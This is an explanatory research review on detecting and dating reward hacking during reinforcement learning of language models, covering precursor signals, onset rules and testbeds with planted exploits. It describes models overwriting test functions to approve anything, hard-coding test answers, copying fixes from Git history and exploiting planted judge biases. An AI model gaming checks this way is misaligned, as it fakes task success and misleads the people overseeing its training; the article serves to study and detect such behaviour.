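# Measuring how early and how reliably training signals warn of reward hacking

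## What does it mean for a training signal to warn of reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model trained on a score finds a way to earn the score without doing the intended task. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Teams often notice hacking only after it has taken over much of a model's behaviour, so researchers have proposed using various quantities recorded during training as early warnings. Testing these proposals requires definitions of "early" and "warning".

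### How a loophole pays

In the basic training loop that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model generates responses to a set of prompts, a scoring function grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights based on the grades. Each graded response is a rollout, each adjustment of the weights is a step, and the complete training process is a run. In the coding experiments in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a typical step used 256 rollouts, 16 for each of 16 prompts, and the average run lasted about 230 steps.

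The proxy reward is the score that drives the updates, and it stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers actually wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Designers train on a proxy because usually nobody can observe the true reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which a second language model acts as the judge. It writes the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, the judge's biases and random noise. In these terms, hacking means that the bias part keeps growing while the true reward stays flat or falls. The trainer sees only the sum, so it can't tell from a rising score whether the true reward or the bias is growing.

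Deng and colleagues gave their models LeetCode programming puzzles with a loophole in the grading. They told the models that a function named run_tests() would check the solution, but didn't show its code. A model could therefore write its own run_tests() that approved anything, and the grader would run the model's version. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing either the full hidden test suite or run_tests(). A wrong program could thus earn 3.5 points, the same as a correct one.

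Once one rollout finds the hack, training can spread it. Deng and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that weights each rollout by subtracting the average score for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 rollouts on a hard puzzle compile but fail and one hacks, the average is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73. The hack then gets a weight of about +3.9 and each honest failure about −0.26, so the update strongly favors the hack. If instead eight rollouts on an easier puzzle are correct, one hacks and seven fail, the hack's weight drops to about +0.9, the same as each correct solution's. In their experiments, ordering puzzles from easy to hard brought on hacking sooner than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that one reason is that hacks on hard puzzles have fewer correct solutions to compete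 with.

### The hack rate as a curve

The hack rate is the share of rollouts at a given training step that use a loophole. Over a run, it typically stays near zero for a while, then climbs and levels off. Onset is the step at which hacking begins under a stated rule. Deng and colleagues, for instance, use the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Published rules differ enough to need separate treatment.

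Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, describe a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained against a test harness with three known holes. The pass rate on the leaky tests climbed to 0.86. The pass rate on a complete test suite, not used in training, peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the hack rate approached 0.65. Lambert calls this pattern over-optimization, in which the true objective improves for a time and then gets worse while the training score rises throughout. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a larger gap, with acceptance by the tests rising from 69.5% to 99.4% as correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes went in the same direction in all five seeds (repeats of the run that differ only in their random choices). That model already hacked in 56.2% of its answers before reinforcement learning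 began, so the experiment had no period before the hacking started in which a signal could have given warning.

These authors could draw both curves because they had set aside a better measure. Training teams usually have no such measure, and even a perfect hack detector would find few hacks early in training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, asked whether one can detect a model's rising propensity to hack before seeing any hacks. It fine-tuned a model to imitate exploits, without reinforcement learning, and found two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts at the first saved checkpoint. At that rate, about one in twenty batches of 256 rollouts would contain a hack. The exploit rate later passed 60%.

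### Leading, coincident and lagging signals

A precursor signal is a quantity, measured during training, that someone claims will change before onset. The main candidates fall into a few kinds:

- KL divergence from the starting model measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy made before training. It is zero when the two agree.
- Response length counts the tokens (words or fragments of words) in an answer, which may swell or collapse if the scoring favours one or the other.
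- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy has become predictable.
- Reward variance is the spread of scores among rollouts, and it shrinks when every rollout does the same thing.
- Probe scores come from questioning a saved copy of the model, or reading its internal activations, for signs that it can identify the loophole.

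KL divergence and entropy are only indirectly connected to hacking. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that neither quantity identifies whether the model's likely answers are correct. But *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, reports a naive GRPO run in which KL divergence climbed steadily while responses collapsed toward the shortest length allowed, and interprets this as reward hacking. In a post on a personal blog, *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, Mukherjee describes a small model that filled every response to the 256-token limit with random numbers. Every rollout then earned the same score, so the reward spread fell to zero, and the KL divergence had risen sharply. Curves like these show that a quantity changed in a run that went wrong, but not that it changed before the hacking began.

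A leading signal changes before hacking begins, a coincident signal changes at about the same time, and a lagging signal changes afterwards. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) presents a score that appears to be coincident, which measures how little reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. The score stayed flat in models that did not hack and rose sharply once the hacking model began to exploit the loophole. A coincident score can detect hacking well, but it gives no advance warning.

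To put a number on the time, one needs an alarm, which is the moment a signal meets a rule that someone fixed in advance ("KL divergence above 0.1 for three steps running", say). Then:

lead time = onset step − alarm step

In a hypothetical run, the alarm goes off at step 140, when three of that step's 256 rollouts hack and nobody has noticed. The hack rate climbs to the chosen onset mark at step 200, so the lead time is 200 − 140 = 60 steps. Had the alarm gone off at step 230, the lead time would have been −30 steps, negative because the alarm was late. The threshold matters as much as the signal. A stricter threshold on the same curve might have set off the alarm at step 210, which would be late even though the signal itself was leading. The totals that Deng and colleagues give for their 4-billion-parameter models work out to about a quarter of a GPU-hour per step, so 60 steps take about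 15 GPU-hours, or a little under four hours on the four chips that each run used. Someone could plausibly look at the rollouts in that time.

Beigi and colleagues report a lead of about 40 steps. Their probe score crossed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking began near step 164. They took both readings from curves averaged over runs. They call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and add that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. The 40 steps are therefore a gap between events on two average curves, and they don't show how well an alarm set beforehand would perform on a new run.

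### Four outcomes, and the alarm that always sounds

For a single run, an alarm and the behaviour it is supposed to predict can combine in four ways.

| | Alarm goes off (before onset, if there is one) | No alarm, or an alarm only after onset |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking occurs | Warned | Missed |
| No hacking occurs (a control run) | False alarm | Correctly quiet |

The detection rate is the share of hacking runs labeled "warned". The false-alarm rate is the share of control runs labeled "false alarm". If an alarm precedes onset in 8 of 10 hacking runs and goes off in 3 of 10 control runs, the detection rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 30%. Neither rate determines the other, because they come from different runs.

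A run that has not hacked by its last step might have done so later, so classifying a run as a control takes some care. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in their judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves, and saw no hacking in two of their eight settings. They suspect that the model needed more steps to find those biases.

In the same experiments, one detector's results fall in different parts of the table. Wang and colleagues took six runs that all ended in hacking and tested a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning one step at a time. It flagged step 332 in a run whose reference onset was step 478, and step 283 in a run with onset at step 301. In a third run it flagged step 169, 53 steps after onset, and in the other three it never flagged anything. Counting the late flag as a miss, that is two warnings and four misses. In the first run, the monitor may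 have caught early traces of self-praise 146 steps before onset, or it may have reacted to something unrelated that hacking happened to follow. That run alone can't show which explanation is right, so control runs are needed.

An alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run, whatever the data, contains no information about reward hacking. Yet on the six runs of Wang and colleagues, where the reference onsets fall between step 68 and step 478, it would have a detection rate of 100% and lead times from 67 to 477 steps. Its average lead time of about 251 steps is about six times the 40 steps of the probe of Beigi and colleagues. Only its false-alarm rate, which is also 100%, shows that the alarm is uninformative.

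It is easy to accidentally build an alarm that goes off in every run, whether or not the model hacks. Any quantity that drifts in the same direction in every run will eventually cross a fixed threshold, and if hacking tends to come late, the crossing will tend to come first. Entropy may be such a quantity. *ReCo* (2026) tracked it in a small mathematics model under ordinary GRPO and found that it declined during training, to 0.04 at the final step. Ordinary training would therefore have set off an alarm for entropy below 0.1.

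KL divergence and response length may also change without reward hacking. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports occasional KL spikes, mostly early in training, in runs it describes as healthy. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), responses grew until they hit a cap of 2,048 tokens and then shrank, and KL divergence fluctuated after they reached the cap. The paper concludes from the shape of the training loss that the model exploited no loopholes. This evidence is weak, because a loss curve cannot show what the answers contained. But if that conclusion is right, two of the signals that accompanied hacking in *Pressure, What Pressure?* also moved a good deal without it.

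A stricter threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases misses and shortens lead times. The ROC curve plots the tradeoff between false alarms and misses, but not lead time.

### What a warning is for

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how people respond to an alarm. One response is to stop the run, or to pause it and repair the environment, in which case a false alarm ends or delays a healthy run. In Deng and colleagues' work, a full run of the larger model took about 49 GPU-hours, little enough that losing one occasionally is acceptable. A frontier developer's run takes far more compute, so losing one is a much larger loss.

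Interrupting training to repair the environment can be well worth it. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in early training and evaluation experiments, models fetched the official fix from a project's Git history or copied the wanted function from leftover build files. The researchers deleted the build files, the duplicate source directories and the Git history that exposed the fixes, and they isolated the test files so that models could not alter them.

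When a signal used this way misses an exploit, the model keeps practising it, and late repair seems to undo only part of the effect. Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was hacking in 40% of its rollouts to the true reward, and the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps. When they later restored the exploitable reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Rogero describes a much larger miss at OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, and the company learned of it only when the system crashed.

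The other use of an alarm is to decide where to look. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each produces 51,200 responses, far more than anyone will read, and an alarm can direct a reviewer to a particular run and stretch of steps. A false alarm wastes an hour or two of the reviewer's time. A miss leaves the run with the scrutiny it would have had anyway, provided that the team still samples some unflagged runs. If reviewers read only what the alarm flags, they treat the absence of an alarm as clearance, and a miss does as much harm as it would under a stopping rule.

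## When does reward hacking begin in a run?

Lead time is measured back from onset, so how early an alarm appears depends on how onset is defined. The 40-step lead that Beigi and colleagues report for their probe assumes that onset was the start of sustained hacking, near step 164. If hacking instead began when the true reward peaked, near step 100, the probe was 24 steps late. More data would not settle which date is right, because the behaviour changed over dozens of steps and where onset falls within them depends on the definition.

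Some researchers date the start of reward hacking to the first hack found, others to the point when the hack rate passes a threshold or the true reward peaks. One recent method combines two conditions.

### The first sampled hack

The earliest defensible start of reward hacking is the step that produced the first hacking rollout. This definition suits a team that treats any hack as serious, but the step it picks out depends on how many rollouts the team samples as well as on the model. At the exploit rate that EleutherAI found at its first checkpoint, a run with 256 rollouts a step should produce its first hack after about 20 steps on average. A model with the same tendency to hack should produce one after about five steps if the run has 1,024 rollouts a step, the top of the range that Deng and colleagues covered.

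A first hack may also be an accident, in which ordinary reasoning leads to code that happens to fool the checker. EleutherAI searched the reasoning that preceded each successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and only 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44.

The first hack can come long before hacking becomes common. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a model with about a billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of stories before training, so with 128 stories in a batch, the first one containing it should turn up within about five steps. Yet after 100 steps, it was still in slightly under half of the stories.

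### A threshold on the hack rate

Most published dates for the start of reward hacking depend on a threshold. EleutherAI asked whether a type of exploit would ever exceed 10% of attempts. It describes that figure as arbitrary and says it tried no others. Deng and colleagues use 50%, which they write as t50, because they want to know when hacking becomes dominant.

In EleutherAI's measurements, the date of onset varies widely with the threshold used to define it. The exploit rate was 0.45% at checkpoint 15, 1.1% at checkpoint 25, 6.6% at 44, 35% at 76, 44% at 100 and 61% at 228. A 1% threshold puts onset between checkpoints 15 and 25, a 10% threshold between 44 and 76, and a 50% threshold between 100 and 228. EleutherAI trained by imitation, so the shape of the curve may not carry over to reinforcement learning. In either kind of training, the spacing of the measurements limits how precisely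 anyone can date a crossing.

The 50% mark matters because, if only hacks earn a fixed bonus, the push towards hacking is strongest when half of the rollouts hack. If a share p of rollouts hack, the variance of the bonus is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The batch then contains the most contrast between hacks and other responses. Prime Intellect found the variance peak within two steps of the 50% crossing in every run that hacked. So when reward variance is tested as a precursor of a 50% onset, its peak should fall almost exactly on the onset.

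A threshold alone can still mislead. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, "whisper" appeared in 84% of responses before any training, so a 50% threshold puts the onset at step 0. The threshold also determines which cases count as hacking. In EleutherAI's test, two types of exploit never passed 10% in the model trained to exploit, so EleutherAI counted them as examples of no hacking in its comparison.

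Sampling noise tends to make the measured onset too early, because a noisy hack rate usually crosses a threshold before the underlying rate does. When the hack rate is near 50%, an estimate from a batch of 256 independent rollouts has a standard error of about three percentage points, and the error is larger when groups of rollouts share a prompt. The measured onset is early by a step or two if the hack rate is rising steeply, but it can be early by dozens of steps if the rate is rising slowly.

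The order of the prompts can also shift when reward hacking appears to begin. One recipe from Deng and colleagues sorted puzzles from those the starting model rarely hacked to those it often hacked. With that ordering, the measured hack rate could rise even if the model never changed. Measuring the hack rate on a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals removes this problem but requires some extra sampling.

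### The peak of the true reward

Another rule dates onset to the step at which the true reward peaks while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This is the over-optimization pattern, which 2022 research on reward models made familiar. Because the rule doesn't require a hack detector, it can catch exploits that nobody thought to look for. But it is mostly limited to experiments, since it needs a trustworthy measure of the true reward.

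True reward peaks when losses begin to outweigh the gains from learning. Hacking can be well under way by then, because a hack that replaces a failed answer doesn't lower true reward. For example, 30% of the rollouts in a run might be correct while the rest fail. Fifty steps later, 35% are correct, 20% hack and 45% fail. True reward has risen by five points and shows no peak, although a fifth of the rollouts now hack.

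Beigi and colleagues found the reverse order, with the peak about 60 steps before sustained hacking. Between the two, they saw an increase in solutions they call narrow-honest, which pass the leaky tests but only part of the complete suite. These solutions probably account for some of the early decline, and whether they count as hacking depends on how hacking is defined.

True reward can also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a learning rate so large that it damages the model. The proxy reward would normally then fall too, so the rule should require that the proxy is still rising. Some runs also have no clear peak, and on a plateau, noise of a few points can put the highest value almost anywhere.

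### A joint rule, step by step

After a run ends, Wang and colleagues use a rule that combines reward and behaviour to identify when reward hacking began. In CHERRL, the test environment they released in June 2026, the proxy reward is a judge's ordinary score (the clean reward) plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a planted bias. The biases include a favoured word, a blessing phrase, self-praise and a rigid three-part format.

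1. At each step they subtract the average clean reward from the average proxy reward. This is the reward gap. Since the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, the gap equals half the share of outputs that earned it.
2. They take the outputs whose proxy score is at least 0.99 and find the share that contain the shortcut, using fixed text patterns. This is the shortcut prevalence. A step with fewer than 20 such outputs gets no value.
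3. They smooth both series by averaging each step with the two before it and the two after it.
4. They combine three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, the candidate onset is the first step at which both smoothed series meet their thresholds.
5. The most common candidate becomes the reference onset, and the earlier step wins a tie. The earliest and latest candidates form an interval around it.

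Requiring both conditions guards against some false onset dates. A phrase that good answers use anyway can be common among high scorers without earning many bonuses, and a fair number of outputs can earn the bonus without scoring well overall. Gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 mean that 16% to 24% of outputs earned the bonus, so the joint rule's hack rate falls between EleutherAI's 10% and Deng and colleagues' 50%.

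The rule omits part of the paper's own definition of hacking, which requires the true reward to be flat or falling. It would therefore still assign an onset to a run in which the clean reward kept rising while the bonus spread. The smoothing also uses two future steps, so it can help date the onset in a finished run but can't be used for a live alarm.

The rule gives the dates below for the six runs that hacked. VerInstruct is a set of instruction-following tasks, and HealthBench is a set of medical questions.

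| Run | Reference onset (step) | Interval | Width (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |

The reference onset is the left edge of the interval in five of the six runs and one step later in the other, although Wang and colleagues describe it as representative of the 12 candidates and not as the left edge. To see how this happens, suppose that prevalence passes 30% at step 95, and the gap passes 0.08 at step 100, 0.10 at step 104 and 0.12 at step 109. All four prevalence thresholds are met before step 100, so the 12 candidates are four each at steps 100, 104 and 109. The tie goes to the earliest, step 100. The reference onset therefore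 tends to be early, which shortens the lead of any alarm that precedes it.

Two authors checked the clean reward by hand on outputs from 24 steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This disagreement is as large as the gap thresholds, but it has little effect on the gap because the same clean score is part of both the proxy and the clean reward and cancels in the subtraction. It can still affect which outputs reach 0.99.

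They also ran a blinded audit in which five of the authors rated the shortcut in 120 responses as absent, emerging or dominant, without seeing the training step, the reward or one another's labels. The responses came from four runs, with ten per run from each of the periods before, around and after the reference onset. All five raters agreed on 85 responses, and only one response was rated both "absent" and "dominant". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.897, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement no better than chance.

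This is good evidence that informed people can recognise the shortcuts consistently, but much weaker evidence for the dates, because the paper reports how well the raters agreed but not whether their ratings rose at the reference step. The raters also co-wrote the paper, so outsiders might agree less. Wang and colleagues call the dates an operational reference and caution against reading them as absolute ground truth.

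### How the rule changes the lead time

In the format run, the candidate onsets range from step 301, the reference onset, to step 443. An alarm at step 350 is 49 steps late by the first and 93 steps early by the last. These two figures differ only in the thresholds used to date the onset. Dropping one of the two conditions would move the onset further. Shortcut prevalence passed 20% near step 171, so the same alarm would be about 180 steps late under a rule based on prevalence alone.

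A simple model shows where such gaps come from. Let p be the hack rate, so that the odds of hacking are p/(1 − p). Suppose that training multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^g, at every step. Then after t steps:

odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(gt)

Taking logarithms, the time needed to go from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂ is:

t = [ln(odds at p₂) − ln(odds at p₁)] / g

When the rate of reward hacking is 1%, the odds of a hack are 1/99, and at 50% they are 1. If the log-odds grow by g per step, the rate takes ln(99)/g steps, or about 4.6/g, to rise from 1% to 50%. With g = 0.05, the odds grow by about 5% a step and the rise takes about 92 steps. It takes about 78 steps from 2% and 44 from 10%.

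An alarm that goes off just as the hack rate reaches 1% has no lead under a 1% rule and a lead of 92 steps under a 50% rule. In the model, the hacks before t50 add up to about ln(2)/g steps' worth of rollouts, or 14 steps. At 256 rollouts a step, that is roughly 3,500 hacks before the onset under a 50% rule.

The constant factor rests on the assumption that every update raises the odds of a hack against all other outputs by the same proportion. The lexical run on HealthBench fits this assumption well. Shortcut prevalence passed 20% at step 93, 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111, which gives a g of about 0.10 for both intervals.

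Prime Intellect's words only partly fit a constant g. "Forgotten" started at 7.8% and reached half of the responses in 11 steps, while "midnight" started at 1.6% and took 18. Both imply a g of about 0.23. At that rate, "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, should have reached 50% in about 28 steps, but it still hadn't after 100. Prime Intellect attributes the delay for rare words to an early search phase. This is plausible because training can't reinforce a word the model hasn't sampled, and at 0.16% about four batches in five would contain no "Tuesday". The starting frequencies are also rough. The three lowest, 0.16%, 0.31% and 0.47%, match what one, two and three hits in 640 responses would give.

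For very rare hacks, 4.6/g is only the last part of the wait. A 1% rule and a 50% rule can be 92 steps apart in a run where the first few hacks took much longer than that to find.

### Abrupt and gradual onsets

The factor g differs widely between runs. In the format run, prevalence passed 20% near step 171, 25% near step 224 and 30% near step 311. Over those 140 steps the odds grew by about 0.4% a step, and the growth slowed along the way. The rate in the HealthBench lexical run was roughly 26 times as high, and at that rate the rise from 20% to 30% would have taken between five and six steps.

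Wang and colleagues suspect that the three-part format was hard to write. When they asked the untrained model directly for each kind of biased answer, it produced the three-part format 66% of the time and the other biases at least 95% of the time. A model that often fails at a hack even when instructed to perform it will presumably take longer to start doing it regularly.

The choice of rule hardly matters when hacking begins abruptly. An alarm at step 50 of the HealthBench lexical run leads onset by 41 to 45 steps. If hacking increases gradually, there may be no meaningful single onset step. A 50% rule would place onset in the format run much later than step 311, if the run reached 50% at all. Runs that never reach the threshold need separate statistical treatment. Deng and colleagues assign them the last step of training, which makes a run that never hacked look like one that hacked at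 the end.

The reward scale can also shift the measured onset of gradual hacking, even if the model hacks on the same schedule. Wang and colleagues repeated the format run with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. Prevalence passed 20% and 30% at almost the same steps each time, but the reference onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262. A likely cause is the reward gap, which grows in proportion to the bonus even if the same share of outputs earns it. If the gap thresholds stayed fixed, 8% of outputs had to earn a bonus of 1.0 for the gap to reach the lowest threshold, compared with 27% for a bonus of 0.3.

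### Errors in the hack labels

Every rule that counts hacks depends on labels, and wrong labels change the step at which hacking appears to begin. Low thresholds are the most sensitive to these errors. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest answers, a 1% rule is met when the true hack rate is only about 0.5%, which is 14 steps too early in the model above with g = 0.05. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the 1% rule is met at step 0. Missed hacks mostly affect high thresholds. A detector that misses one hack in five delays a 50% rule by about 10 steps, until the true rate is 62.5%.

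Even a perfect detector needs a definition of a hack. Deng and colleagues count successful uses of the run_tests() loophole, failed attempts, and correct programs that come with a harmful run_tests(). A run_tests() is harmful if it would approve a trivial placeholder, reject the reference solution or check less than the full suite does. This hack rate measures how often the model tampers, including tampering that earns no extra reward, so it can rise while the true reward stays the same.

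In their other environment, where the model can see a few example tests, they take the opposite approach. A response counts as a hack only if it passes every visible test and fails every hidden one, so honest programs that miss a few edge cases aren't counted. But a program that hard-codes the examples and returns 0 for everything else isn't counted either if the answer to any hidden test is 0. The measured hack rate is therefore probably too low, and the measured onset too late.

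EleutherAI excluded two of its ten types of exploit, hard-coded answers and deliberately slow code, from its main analysis because plain bad programming often triggered the same flaw in the checker. The lexical run on VerInstruct had a milder form of this problem. The favoured words already appeared in some ordinary answers before the shortcut took hold, which helps explain why the interval there is 46 steps wide.

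### Hacking that fades and returns

All these rules are easiest to apply when the hack rate rises and stays high. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a pattern in which it doesn't. They trained two models, of about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code.

From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in a large share of rollouts. Most of these attempts failed because the models wrote real checks that their own solutions could not pass. From about step 10, the models went back to trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests but replaced the checks with print statements that always passed, and successful hacks soon dominated. The pattern appeared in both models and across five seeds.

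If attempts count as hacking, it began at the first step. If only successes count, it began near step 25. An alarm at step 12 is therefore about 12 steps late under the first definition and 13 steps early under the second. The definition can also change whether a run counts as hacking at all. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving honestly and never reached the final phase. If it started with the same failed attempts, it would be a hacking run under a definition that counts attempts, but a control run under one that requires lasting success.

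One remedy is to define onset as the first step after which the hack rate stays above the threshold for a set number of steps. Prime Intellect similarly uses "liftoff" to mean crossing 50% and staying there. The required period must be longer than a brief early burst. If a run crosses the threshold in its last few steps, there is no way to tell whether the hack rate would have stayed above it.

Some runs have more than one real onset. In one run, Beigi and colleagues restored the exploitable reward and hacking returned within 22 steps. An alarm that gave 40 steps of warning before the first onset could hardly do the same before the second, because it would have to fire before the reward was restored.

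### What a report of onset should state

Readers need to be able to recompute the onset to check a lead time, so the report should give the exact rule, including its thresholds, smoothing and any persistence requirement. It should also explain how hacks were labelled, whether attempts count, and how often the labels were wrong on a hand-checked sample. Finally, it should state how many rollouts were behind each measurement, how far apart the measurements were, and whether the prompts stayed the same throughout.

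Before looking at the signal, the team should choose the rule that defines when reward hacking begins. In the format run, choosing among the 12 threshold pairs afterwards could change the lead time by 142 steps.

The report should also show the curve around the onset step. Wang and colleagues recommend three pieces of evidence: a stretch before onset where the shortcut is weak or absent, the stretch where it rises, and a later one where the model still earns reward for it. An early version of their detection agent misplaced the onset in the VerInstruct lexical run because it mostly compared the first and last checkpoints. It correctly concluded that the model was hacking, but put the onset at step 631, the final checkpoint, when the reference onset was step 116.

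Finally, the lead time should come with the range that the onset interval implies.

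## How are test runs made in which the start of hacking is known?

Testing a warning signal requires runs in which hacking began at a known step and runs in which it never began. Ordinary training provides neither, because the true reward usually can't be observed. Wang and colleagues add that when a language model is the judge, the effects of its many biases are hard to separate and nobody knows when the hacking started.

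Unknown loopholes also make the control runs unreliable. For two months, models exploited OpenAI's internal software unnoticed. Anyone sorting the runs during that time would have labeled them free of hacking, and a correct alarm in one of them would have been counted as false.

Runs in which people found hacking are a biased sample. Prime Intellect notes that much of what researchers know comes from cases where someone noticed a model behaving oddly and worked backwards to the flaw in the reward. If people tend to look at runs where responses suddenly grew longer, most known hacking runs will show a jump in length. A test on those runs would then overstate how well response length detects hacking.

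Researchers therefore plant the exploit themselves. Since they know what the hack looks like, they can label each rollout. They also use a second, better measure of success that isn't part of the reward.

### A judge with a planted bias

In CHERRL, the reward is a clean score plus a bonus for a planted bias. Two copies of one language model act as the judges. The first scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, and the second checks only for the bias. Wang and colleagues train a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on the sum, and log the two parts separately to date the onset of hacking. They combine four biases with two sets of tasks to make eight settings, with one bias in each run.

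A comparison with models trained on the clean score alone shows how much the hacking reduced performance. On HealthBench's medical questions, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. With the favoured-word and tone bonuses it was 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model's score, so a model can hack and still improve.

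The "clean" judge gives no planted bonus, but it is still a language model with its own biases. The model being trained could learn to exploit those biases in any run without widening the gap between the two rewards. A CHERRL run in which the gap doesn't widen is therefore free of the planted hack but may contain others.

### Coding tasks with a weak check

Deng and colleagues built two loopholes into LeetCode problems. In the first, on 992 problems, the model can write its own run_tests() function. In the second, on 950 problems, the prompt includes example tests, and code that passes only those earns the same 3 points as code that passes the full hidden suite. In one rollout, a program that was supposed to count the ways of colouring a grid returned the right number for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

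Each rollout gets one of three labels:

- A hack exploits the loophole under the rules described earlier.
- A correct answer passes the full suite without tampering.
- "Other" covers everything else, including code that doesn't compile, gives wrong answers or runs out of time.

The third label matters because a hack can replace either a correct answer or a failure. With only "hack" and "not hack", one couldn't tell whether a rising hack rate was reducing the model's real ability. The labels somewhat understate ability, since a working program with a harmful run_tests() counts as a hack.

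Before training, Deng and colleagues sampled the starting model 1,024 times on each problem in the first set and 256 times on each in the second, so they knew roughly how often it already hacked each problem. However, 305 of their 325 runs use the first loophole and only 20 use the second.

The prompt for the second loophole is also questionable. It includes instructions to write "the most minimalist" code, which "should pass the example test cases shown above", and ends with a request for code that is as easy as possible. A model that hard-codes the examples is arguably following those instructions. The label is still clear, but the behaviour is less obviously the kind of cheating a developer would worry about.

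*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a stricter design that uses 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases. An honest solution should fail these tests, so passing them is evidence of a hack. The disadvantage is that honest solutions earn little reward, which makes the environment unlike most training.

### Many exploits and a secure checker

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* introduces Djinn, a library of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own vulnerable checker, and a secure checker measures correctness more reliably. The exploits range from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the test inputs. Because the checker computes the expected answers from those inputs, the program can switch to inputs whose answers it already knows. Every problem description contains hints about the exploit, disguised as specifications, logs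 or error messages.

The measure of hacking is the difference between the two checkers' rewards, averaged over a batch. It also counts some honest programs as hacks, because some vulnerable checkers tested too little and missed bugs that the secure checker caught. EleutherAI says that this accounted for many of the apparent hacks in the training run it shows, and that later versions of the dataset have fewer such cases. Comparing the checkers can show that a reward was undeserved, but someone still has to read the code to see whether the model exploited the intended flaw.

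### A hidden word

Prime Intellect made the label almost impossible to get wrong. In its main experiments, the same small model that wrote the forest stories writes short prose under explicit rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. Simple programs check the rules and produce a visible reward. A hidden reward pays for a word that the prompt never mentions, such as "silver". With w as the weight on the hidden part:

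combined reward = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

The word is either in the response or not, so no judge has to decide what counts as a hack. Setting w to zero gives a control run. A 100-step experiment took half an hour and cost $0.64, which makes repeats affordable.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the model can write "silver" without planning or understanding how the reward works. A signal that depends on the model reasoning about its checker would therefore have little to detect.

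### What decides whether the model finds the exploit

A model may never use a planted exploit. In two CHERRL settings, the model never exploited the planted bias. These were the tone bias on instruction-following tasks and the format bias on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the behaviours these biases reward are rare in those domains.

For the six runs that did hack, they compared the onset with how often the shortcut accompanied success early on. They took the outputs from the first 60 steps, before any of the six had reached onset, and counted a clean score above 0.5 as a success. If p is the share of successes that contain the shortcut and q is the share of failures that contain it, then:

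odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)]

A ratio above 1 means the shortcut is more common in good answers than in bad ones, and a ratio below 1 means the opposite. If 12% of good answers and 20% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.136 and 0.25, and the ratio is 0.55.

| Run | Odds ratio | Reference onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
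| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 |

Shortcuts that appeared more often in successful answers tended to spread sooner. The proposed explanation is that training on the clean score reinforces everything in a good answer, including any harmless phrase it contains. A shortcut that appears mostly in bad answers is reinforced only by its bonus.

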